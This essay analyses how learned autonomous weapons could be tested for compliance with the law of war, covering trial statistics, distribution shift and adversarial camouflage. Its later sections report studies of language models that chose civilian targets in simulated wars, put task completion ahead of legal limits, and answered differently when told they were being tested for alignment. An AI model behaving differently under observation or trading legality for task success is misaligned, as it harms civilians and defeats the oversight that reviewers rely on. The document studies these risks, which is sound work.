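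It is a weaker reply to the worry about unpredictability. Commanders have a lifetime's experience of other people, and can often guess when a soldier will make mistakes, such as in fog or after two nights without sleep. Networks can fail where people would not. Cohen and colleagues note that someone can usually change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for the human eye to notice. Soldiers can also say that they are unsure, or question an order that no longer makes sense. And 10,000 copies of one network all make the same mistake, unlike an army's soldiers.

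Engineers can run a fixed network on a million recorded scenes and find out exactly what it does with each one, which nobody can do with a soldier. The comparison favours the machine if the recordings closely match the battlefield, and otherwise favours the soldier. The network's opacity matters mostly because it makes it hard to tell whether the recordings match the battlefield the commander faces.

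### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want stronger guarantees that also cover an AI system's surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining a world model, which describes how the system's environment behaves, with a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier would produce a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

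For a weapon that attacks warships in the open sea, the world model might describe which vessels use the area, how they move and how the sensor responds to them. The specification might require the chance of striking a civilian vessel during a six-hour mission to be below 1 in 10,000. If the verifier could establish that the weapon meets this requirement, the commander would have much of what they need to make a judgment in advance.

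The main objection concerns the world model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cautions that formal guarantees hold only within an idealised model, and that their value in reality depends on how well the model describes it. The proposal partly addresses this by saying that the world model doesn't have to be complete, and that where feasible it should err on the side of including too many possible effects. At sea, engineers could assume that fishing boats might appear anywhere, even if they usually stay near the coast. In a town, equally cautious assumptions about where civilians might be would probably rule out a guarantee for any weapon that ever fired.

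Critics also doubt that the methods are ready. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current techniques cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable AI models, but that further work may make them useful. This limit applies less to a target recogniser, which can be far smaller. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) recommends several types of assurance, including software that monitors a system in use and checks its behaviour against written rules. It also calls testing crucial, even though tests provide no formal guarantee.

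Modelling the enemy is likely to be the hardest part of the proposal for a weapon. An opponent who learns that the verifier has assumed warships and fishing boats keep apart can start sailing them together, whereas winds and currents don't change in response to such assumptions.

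## What trials and tests can show

Engineers can't prove that a recogniser will label an unfamiliar vehicle correctly, so the American case for learned weapons depends heavily on testing. Testers run the weapon through many scenes, count its mistakes, and infer how often it will make mistakes in use. The inference is sound only if the weapon is used in the same kinds of scene, and even then a sound inference can take more trials than people expect.

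### How many trials are enough

Suppose an army wants evidence that its weapon wrongly attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it encounters. Each trial is an encounter with a civilian vehicle, chosen at random from those the weapon could meet under its conditions of use. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no error in one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of no error in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want a weapon with an error rate of *p* to have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, so they require (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. They take logarithms and divide by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

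*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

Testers need 2,995 trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, and 29,956 to show that it is below one in 10,000. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, they can estimate the number as 3/*p*, where *p* is the error rate.

How low *p* needs to be depends partly on how many civilians the weapon will encounter. At one error per 1,000 encounters, a weapon beside a track that ten civilian vehicles use during each mission would wrongly attack an average of one vehicle per 100 missions. Beside a motorway that 10,000 civilian vehicles use during each mission, it would wrongly attack an average of ten per mission.

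Statisticians say such a result has 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a weapon with an error rate of one in 1,000 would have passed only about 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that the weapon has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. If a manufacturer submitted 20 versions with that error rate, the chance that at least one would pass is about 64 per cent, so a legal reviewer should ask how many earlier versions failed. The test also rejects many weapons that meet the standard. A weapon with a true error rate of one in 2,000 would complete 2,995 trials without an error only about 22 per cent of the time.

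If the testers decide in advance to tolerate one error, they need 4,742 trials to support the same claim. If they plan 2,995 trials and extend the test to 4,742 only when an error occurs, a weapon with an error rate of one in 1,000 has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing. After one error in 2,995 trials, they could instead stop and claim only that the error rate is below about one in 630.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the army has 3,000 recordings of 30 civilian vehicles, each recorded from 100 directions. If the recogniser's mistakes depend almost entirely on the vehicle, the recordings are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. Thirty trials without an error would support only the claim that the weapon attacks fewer than about 9.5 per cent of civilian vehicle designs.

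A software update in principle resets the count of trials to zero, because the old trials tested a different program. Engineers might reasonably keep the old results if they changed only the radio code. Keeping them would be much harder to justify after retraining the recogniser, because training changes many parameters at once and can cause mistakes on scenes that the previous version handled correctly. Replaying old recordings through the new version takes little effort, but if engineers keep choosing between versions by their results on the same recordings, they gradually fit the weapon to those recordings.

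#### When testing is hopeless

Testing alone can't establish extremely high reliability. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs for tasks such as controlling an aircraft, with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A program that failed at this rate would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

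Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers repair each fault they find and use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the repaired program is. In one earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.00077 after six. They calculated that even if this trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The trend would be an even poorer guide for a recogniser, because retraining it to remove one fault also changes other parts of its behaviour.

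A learned weapon probably doesn't need to be this reliable. IHL contains no rule about one failure in a billion, and an army can carry out 2,995 trials. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Such a level may be enough for a few strikes in a place with few civilians.

Collecting and labelling test scenes is probably a bigger obstacle than computer time. Butler and Finelli point out that testers have to check each answer, which often takes much longer than producing it. A computer could process 29,956 recorded scenes quickly, but somebody has to record that many independent encounters and establish what each vehicle was. If each live encounter took an hour to stage and record, recording them all would take almost three and a half years without a break.

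### The same recogniser in two places

Suppose trials have established that a recogniser flags 95 per cent of military vehicles as targets and 2 per cent of civilian ones. If an area contains *M* military and *C* civilian vehicles, the share of flagged vehicles that are military is

0.95*M* / (0.95*M* + 0.02*C*).

Among 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, the recogniser flags 9.5 military and 19.8 civilian vehicles on average, so about 32 per cent of those flagged are military. Among 90 military and 10 civilian vehicles, it flags 85.5 military and 0.2 civilian vehicles on average, so about 99.8 per cent of those flagged are military.

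A commander who knew these figures and let the weapon attack every flagged vehicle in the first area would find it very hard to argue that she had directed the attack at military objectives. In the second area, she could make a serious case that the weapon was reliable enough, but she would still have to consider proportionality and whether a feasible alternative would spare the civilians.

The mix of vehicles also determines how much testing the army needs. Suppose it wants at least 99 per cent of flagged vehicles to be military and at least 95 per cent of military vehicles to be flagged. In the first area, the recogniser could then flag no more than about one civilian vehicle in 10,300, and testers would need about 30,900 error-free trials to support that rate. In the second, it could flag up to 8.6 per cent of civilian vehicles, and testers would need only 34 error-free trials.

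These calculations depend on an estimate of who is in the area. Testing the weapon can't provide that estimate, and who is there may change after activation. If 900 vehicles carrying refugees drive into the second area, the recogniser will flag about 18 civilian vehicles instead of an average of 0.2. The commander's advance judgment is then out of date, even though the weapon's error rate hasn't changed.

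### Recognisers in new surroundings

The example also assumes that the weapon's error rates are the same everywhere, and experiments on distribution shift give good reason to doubt this.

Synthetic aperture radar can form images of the ground at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have compared vehicle recognisers on MSTAR, a public collection of these radar images showing ten types of military vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network that correctly identified the vehicle in 99.1 per cent of the test images. Shaya then repeated the training and testing with the vehicles blanked out, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around the edge of each image. The retrained network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

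Researchers have known since 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same ground, so a network can score well by learning the ground. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) presents a larger collection, covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of surroundings. Shaya trained networks on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on other images from those scenes and on images from a factory site, a town and woodland.

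| Part of the image given to the network | Correct in familiar scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

This network's accuracy was 96.8 per cent in the familiar scenes and 22.8 per cent in the new ones, while guessing would give 2.5 per cent. An army that tested it only on the familiar scenes would have seen no sign of the drop. Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 percentage points, which suggests that the background was misleading the network. But a network that received only the vehicle still made far more mistakes in the new scenes than in the familiar ones, so the background can't be the whole explanation.

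The network had to choose among 40 civilian models, so its errors do not show that a weapon would mistake three-quarters of civilian vehicles for tanks. Confusing one van with another would harm nobody if the weapon attacked neither, and telling tanks from vans should be easier than telling 40 civilian models apart. The paper is a preprint by a single author, but the collection's own benchmark supports its main finding. In that benchmark, similar networks were between 12.9 and 33.6 per cent accurate after the same change of scene.

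A model that other researchers had trained on about 180,000 radar images didn't solve the problem either. It relied on the background more than Shaya's main network did, and it was 16.8 per cent accurate in the new scenes.

Shaya also varied the angle at which the radar looked down at the vehicles, while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Networks trained at a single angle identified between 83 and 89 per cent of vehicles at that angle. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. If a weapon approached from an untested height, the error rate that testers had measured over the same ground might therefore no longer apply.

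Another of Shaya's experiments is relevant to software updates. Armies often have reference images of some vehicles from a particular angle but not of others. When no vehicle type had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, the network's accuracy on the types under study was 22.4 per cent. When Shaya added images at the test angle for most of the other types, accuracy on the types still without them fell to 9.0 per cent, and the network misidentified most of their images as types it had learned from that angle. By the same mechanism, an update that adds many pictures of enemy trucks could make a weapon worse at recognising an ambulance.

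A detector may also perform worse with a new camera. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compared detectors on several collections of thermal images. In one transfer between camera systems, the detector scored 0.459, while a detector trained on images from the system under test scored 0.690. Some other transfers scored below 0.095. The collections also differed in viewing angle and scenery, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from the cameras. This uncertainty may not matter much to a legal reviewer, since an army that replaces a sensor can't assume the old trials still apply.

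#### How far engineers can repair the damage

Some losses in performance become smaller once engineers know what to prepare for. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested detectors on camouflaged military vehicles. They had 360 training photographs of 15 types of vehicle without camouflage, and 303 real test photographs of seven of those types under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Detectors trained only on the uncamouflaged photographs did much worse on the camouflaged vehicles.

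The team then used image-generating models to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs. They measured the results with mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The score rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. It rose by only 4.4 points for multi-spectral camouflage, and only after the team had adjusted the image generator using a few real examples.

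This is encouraging, but the engineers knew in advance which change they were preparing for. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. Adapting detectors to new regions improved detection there by 4 to 23 per cent over detectors trained only on the original region. Two of the team work at the US Army Research Laboratory. Adapting a weapon in this way produces a new version, which needs new trials.

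To test for distinction, testers also have to measure how often a system mistakes civilian objects for military ones. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, a 2026 paper on ready-made detectors, uses new military imagery that includes tanks, army trucks, civilian cars and buses, but merges them all into one class called "vehicle" to accommodate models trained on civilian pictures. This is a sensible way to test whether a detector notices vehicles, but a perfect score would provide no evidence about distinction.

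### Tests against an enemy who cheats

Error-free trials on random scenes are evidence only of how rarely a recogniser fails on scenes it meets by chance. A recogniser that fails on one scene in 50,000 will very probably pass a test of 2,995 random scenes, and the failure will rarely matter in ordinary use. But an enemy who discovers that scene can present it every time. Random trials, however many, can't measure the error rate against such an enemy, because the enemy chooses the scenes.

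*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) included a small physical experiment with printed model vehicles 18 centimetres long. The researchers had designed the camouflage in simulation, and the detector missed every physical sample. They describe this as evidence that such deception could transfer to the real world. The evidence is limited because the models were small and there were too few images for the usual accuracy score.

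Hiding a military vehicle mainly harms the army trying to attack it. Civilians face more danger if deception leads a weapon to attack something civilian, and an experiment on missed vehicles doesn't measure how often that would happen. A test programme should therefore report missed military targets separately from attacks on civilians and civilian objects.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has run two programmes on the problem, the first of which was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). The *GARD* programme page explains that defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and that common ways of evaluating them were often too simple to be relevant to security. GARD's researchers published a virtual testbed called Armory, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, a set of images for studying physical deception, and training material based on common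 ideas for defences. DARPA (2021) described these tools as a starting point for skilled evaluators.

In March 2024 a DARPA official said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The programme was due to wind down that fiscal year. Its published tools let others run better tests, but they aren't evidence that any particular weapon resists deception.

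DARPA announced the later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). Most earlier demonstrations of deceiving AI models took place in laboratories, where the researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings, so they may not show how well deception would work in a real operation. In the 24-month SABER programme, a red team, which plays the enemy, attacks autonomous ground and air systems during realistic exercises.

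According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the ability to assess deployed military systems for such weaknesses is still limited, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Neither critics nor defenders can therefore claim that testing has settled whether attacks that work in the laboratory would work against a moving weapon in bad weather. DARPA's public descriptions of SABER set out its aims and exercises but give no results.

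Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling at random. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes software that looks for dangerous situations in simulated driving, and suggests using it to test drone navigation or target identification under jamming. Its developers have tried it on automatic emergency braking with an industrial partner. This kind of search may find a failure in a day that thousands of random trials would miss. It doesn't measure how often the failure would occur in use, so an army would need both kinds of test.

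### Whether the promised testing happens

The text of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 addresses many of these problems. As the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains, the directive requires testers to check that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". If the system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must go through testing and evaluation again to ensure that it has kept its safety features and still operates as intended.

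As the Research Service summarizes it, the retesting rule doesn't set a number of trials, so anything from a quick check that a weapon still stays within its boundaries to 29,956 new encounters might count as a retest. The Service also gives no example of the department retesting a learned weapon. Senior officials haven't publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, so outsiders have little way to judge how the rule works in practice.

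The department must report to Congress each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of these weapons. A deputy secretary who waives the senior-level review because of urgent military need must also notify Congress. As the Service describes it, the waiver applies to that review and doesn't cancel the testing.

The department has cut the office that oversees operational tests, in which troops try a weapon under realistic conditions. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 as an independent check on the armed services. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that affected the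 department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

Sources disagree about the office's size before the cuts. The appendix to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists civilian posts totalling 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A defence official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians and 12 military staff worked there before the reorganisation. A critical letter from members of the congressional armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites GAO for a fall from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The cut was severe by any of these counts, though GAO's appendix suggests that the office later regained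 some posts.

GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Staff told GAO they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this increased the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

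One of the gaps in expertise was in electronic warfare, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Electronic warfare includes jamming radio links, so this gap could matter for a weapon that needs a link to receive updated instructions or an order to stop.

The oversight list had contained 265 programmes a year earlier. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, ended or merged, or because the office judged oversight unnecessary. Oversight of middle-tier acquisition, a faster route for developing and fielding weapons, is more worrying. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such efforts, according to the letter. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services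 could use this route to avoid some testing requirements.

An earlier GAO audit, from December 2025, called the department's test organisation "reactive" and recommended adding leading practices to its policies. GAO reported that the department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The letter states that neither the department nor the services had addressed any of them by 12 August 2026. It also objects that the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July, which would make it harder for people outside government to check the testers' findings.

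This evidence weakens the argument that the directive's requirements are themselves evidence of adequate testing, but it does not prove that the Pentagon has fielded a badly tested learned weapon. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops. The audits also cover weapons in general, and the test office oversees tests but is not the only organisation that plans and runs them. The office's *2025 Annual Report* states that the department's test facilities, policies and workforce must keep pace with autonomy and AI, which will be harder with fewer specialists.

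### Can narrow conditions of use make testing manageable?

Defenders of learned weapons can reply that an armed force need only clear a weapon for a few kinds of target, in one kind of terrain, for a short time, and test it under those conditions. A third American working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), supports this approach. According to the paper, the directive requires commanders to use weapons in keeping with their design, testing and certification, and the amount of testing should reflect the potential consequences of an unintended attack.

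Limiting the conditions in which a weapon may be used can greatly reduce the number of trials it needs. Suppose a recogniser might be used in five kinds of terrain, from four ranges of viewing angle, in three kinds of weather, by day or by night, which makes 120 combinations. If results from one combination are no evidence about the others, testers need 2,995 error-free trials for each, or 359,400 in total, to support an error rate below one in 1,000 everywhere. If the army clears the weapon only for desert, one range of angles, clear weather and daylight, they need 2,995. Some results would probably carry over between combinations, but Shaya's experiments give testers reason not to assume this.

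The American paper gives two examples of narrow use. An autonomous weapon might operate only inside an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex. Or its sensors might respond only to a signature that civilian objects generally don't produce, such as enemy radar signals.

Both examples are persuasive, partly because they require so little of a learned recogniser. Inside the headquarters, the weapon resembles artillery aimed at the whole complex, and the attack relies mostly on the commander's knowledge of the site. An engineer can specify a radar signature by hand. Neither example covers the harder task of finding army trucks among civilian ones, where a trained model would be most useful to an army and would need the most trials.

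Narrow conditions help only if the weapon can be kept within them. Ordinary software can enforce a boundary, a time limit and a range of approach angles. A weather forecast or a light sensor could prevent a launch at dusk. But an army can't rely on all civilians to obey an order to stay away from an area, and the enemy has a strong incentive to create conditions that the testers left out. Under the directive, if circumstances change and a weapon can't complete its attack as intended, it should end the attack or ask an operator for more input. That requires the weapon to detect the change, or an operator to notice it and still have a working link.

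An army could improve its evidence by flying the recogniser, unable to fire, over the intended area for several days while analysts check what it would have attacked. This would test it in nearly the same conditions as actual use, including on local vehicles the designers had never considered. But it would take time, and the analysts would need another way to find out what each vehicle was.

Limiting a weapon to a small area and a short mission helps testers most at sea or in an empty desert, where those limits exclude most civilian objects. In a town they exclude far fewer. Even one street during one hour may contain buses, ambulances, delivery vans, water tankers and tractors, and testers would need enough independent examples of each.

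## Experiments on legal assessments by machines and by people

Even with a perfect recogniser, a person or a computer program still has to assess whether a strike would be lawful. Researchers have tested both on this task. The results give some idea of how well each would perform, but they can't determine whether the law allows a commander to leave proportionality assessments to a machine.

### Rules that people write for machines

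Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, from the late 2000s, is software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes a strike and the weapon that would carry it out. It first turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "this is an enemy vehicle" or "this is a cemetery". It then compares them with a list of prohibitions, from IHL and the rules of engagement, and a list of obligations, which are the attacks the robot has been ordered to make. A strike must break no prohibition and fulfil at least one obligation. Finally, the governor looks for a combination of available weapon and aiming point that keeps the estimated civilian harm within a limit, which is higher for more important targets.

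A computer can carry out these steps quickly once it has the inputs. But the governor depends on the statements being true, and on somebody having ranked the targets by importance and decided how much civilian harm each rank justifies. In a simulation, the programmers supply all of this.

In 2023 Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers published a rule-based model that sets out the legal tests and variables for a hypothetical targeting system. A much simpler rule is enough to show what any model of this type takes as given. Let *s* be 1 if the target is a military objective and 0 if it isn't, *h* the expected harm to civilians, *a* the military advantage on some numerical scale, and *k* the harm that one unit of advantage justifies. The program permits an attack only if

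*s* = 1 and *h* ≤ *ka*.

Suppose a strike on a military objective has an expected harm *h* of 3 and an advantage *a* of 2. If *k* is 2, the program permits the strike, because 3 is less than 4. If *k* is 1, it forbids the same strike, because 3 is more than 2. The arithmetic is correct both times, but neither the program nor IHL provides the value of *k*. The values of *s* and *h* have to come from sensors and intelligence reports, and the value of *a* has to come from somebody who knows the state of the campaign.

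### What language models know about the law of war

Programmers of rule-based systems have to anticipate every type of fact that might matter. A language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. It can respond to a description of a situation that nobody foresaw, but it is far more opaque than a list of rules.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested about twenty language models on 519 multiple-choice questions. The researchers used other language models to draft the questions from American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and official ethics, and people checked the answers against those texts. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4 per cent, and the worst averaged 81.1 per cent. Most of the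 models were small or already old, so current ones might well score higher.

These scores measure legal judgment less well than they appear to. Some questions aren't about attacks, including one on how an ethics official should handle an inquiry into an officer's financial disclosure. Another question describes a target whose destruction would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct option is that the attack may proceed only if the harm isn't excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A commander would have to decide whether 15 casualties would be excessive, but a model can choose the correct option just by recognising the proportionality rule.

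Models appear to do worse when they have to apply the law themselves, at least in the neighbouring field of human rights law. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on realistic scenarios that lawyers and other professionals had annotated. The tasks follow the steps of a lawyer's reasoning, from identifying the issue to applying the rule and proposing a remedy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' overall scores ranged from 0.339 to 0.577, and their scores on single tasks ranged from 0.025 to 0.774. The gap between the two tests is in the direction one would expect, but they use different scoring and different law, so their results aren't directly comparable.

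Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, instead gave eight models requests that explicitly violated IHL. Most of the models refused, though some refusals were clearer than others. This is reassuring about crude misuse but less informative about weapons. A weapon would usually have a lawful order, such as "destroy the tanks in this valley", and would have to detect that carrying it out in a particular spot would be unlawful.

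### Models in command of simulated operations

The most detailed test of this harder task is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It uses 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Each of nine models played a commander and wrote its own plan. The scenarios contained legal problems such as human shields, cultural sites, and military objectives beside protected buildings. The compliance score is the share of these problems for which the model's plan broke no rule.

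| Model | Legal constraints the model mentioned | Compliance score | Scenarios the model refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
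| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Models whose answers mentioned more of the legal constraints also broke fewer rules. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because a model had missed a constraint. Prompting five of the models to reason step by step raised their compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points and brought Claude Opus 4.6's to 94.5 per cent.

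Even that score would be poor for a weapon that makes many decisions. If the errors were independent, a system with 94.5 per cent compliance would have only about a 57 per cent chance of getting through ten such problems without a violation. The researchers chose scenarios with legal difficulties, so the violation rate in ordinary operations could be much lower. But the law also applies in difficult situations, and the larger models tended to fail in those that matter most here. They avoided gross violations but sometimes misjudged proportionality when several objectives competed. Across all nine models, disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of violations, attacks on protected sites 27 per cent, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 per cent.

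The three small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. Their results matter because an enemy can jam the radio link to a large model in a data centre, and the weapon would then depend on a model small enough to run on board. Li and colleagues ran the small models on a gaming laptop, where an average decision took between 27 and 31 seconds. The target was five seconds. They then compressed the models by storing each parameter in four bits, but the models were still too slow in most scenarios, and the compliance score of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. This limit seems temporary, since better chips and better small models would both help.

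There are reasons for caution about all these figures. Three of the nine models tested also did the scoring, using checklists written by three military law experts. On a sample of 27 scenarios, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each agreed with human experts about 25 times, and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed 23 times. Scoring errors of that size could easily explain the gap between the top two models, though not the gap between large models and small ones. The paper also dates its tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March, so its account of the procedure contains at least one mistake. The sample is also small. If each scenario counted as one trial, a perfect score on all 136 would only support the claim that the violation rate is below 2.2 per cent.

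Li and colleagues also gave the models incomplete information, as happens in war. With 40 per cent of the sentences missing, Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and with 60 per cent missing it fell to 0.52. Replacing 40 per cent of the data with contradictory reports lowered it to 0.48. The score covers target choice, force allocation, timing and the protection of friendly troops, but not civilians, so the fall is evidence of worse tactics and only indirectly of worse legal compliance. The written plans are more troubling legally. When facts were missing, the plans were seldom more cautious and seldom included requests for more information. If the text no longer mentioned nearby civilians but still gave troop numbers, the plans often just compared the troop numbers.

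#### Knowing the rule and choosing the target

A model can propose actions that break a rule it has learned. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) simulated 90 air conflicts, 30 with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on military targets, on dual-use targets such as bridges and power facilities, and on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

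All three models chose civilian targets in some simulations, at rates ranging from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent of simulations. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The list named each target, so misidentification can't explain these choices. GPT-4o chose civilian targets even though it tied for first place in the multiple-choice test.

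The models also accepted more harm as a conflict went on. Drinkall used three past attacks to assign each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

All three models are now out of date, and they were playing heads of state in a game with a fixed menu of actions, which is very different from controlling a weapon. Drinkall presents the results as illustrations of possible risks. The study is mainly useful for showing that a score on a legal quiz doesn't predict conduct. A legal reviewer would need to see what a system does over a long series of decisions.

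#### Behaviour under test and in use

Reviewers also have to consider whether a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The 32 scenarios combined low or high values for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged each scenario ten times as it stood and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

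That sentence lowered the average from 20.72 to 7.29, and the average fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models with it. The change occurred mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight they gave to civilian victims.

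The experiment concerns the decision to go to war, which a separate body of law governs, and Chupilkin doesn't claim that any model deceived anyone. But the same problem could affect a legal review of a weapon. If the scenarios are recognisable as tests, reviewers may be measuring how the system behaves in tests rather than in use. The problem mostly concerns systems that use a language model for the legal assessment, because a recogniser that receives only an image can't read a sentence about being tested. Reviewers could reduce the problem by replaying recordings from real operations in exactly the format the system would receive in use.

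### Building systems to follow the law

Some researchers want developers to train AI systems to comply with the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field. One approach is to design a system to obey the rules that would bind a person in its place, whether or not those rules legally apply to the system. Another is to use lawyers' methods of interpretation, such as comparing a new case with earlier ones, when the rules are unclear. A third is to use legal concepts as a model for making AI systems reliable and trustworthy. Some scholars would also change the law to impose duties directly on AI systems.

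For a weapon, the first approach would mean software that blocks an unlawful strike even after a commander has authorised the mission. This could add protection without moving the legal duty from the commander to the machine. The software wouldn't need to judge the law better than people do, provided that it only ever stopped attacks and that stopping them didn't endanger anyone else. Kolt and colleagues write that AI systems can't yet effectively make the complex normative judgments that reasoning from earlier cases requires, and they regard compliance with law as a minimum standard alongside other safeguards.

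Experiments outside warfare suggest that such a brake might be unreliable for now. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that do commercial work, found that the agents tended to put completing the task ahead of legal limits. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's. In scenarios with an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were at risk, changing the circumstances shifted people's answers a great deal but barely affected the models'. According to the paper, this is probably because developers train models to follow instructions. A system that gives new circumstances too little weight would be badly suited to the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, even if commanders might welcome a weapon that sticks to its orders.

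### What a correct answer on paper leaves untested

In most of these tests, the researchers supply the facts. The multiple-choice question states that 15 civilian casualties are likely. Drinkall's list identifies the hospital as a hospital, and Chupilkin's scenarios state whether civilian victims would be few or many. In combat, the system would have to work out these facts from sensor data and reports, some of which would be wrong.

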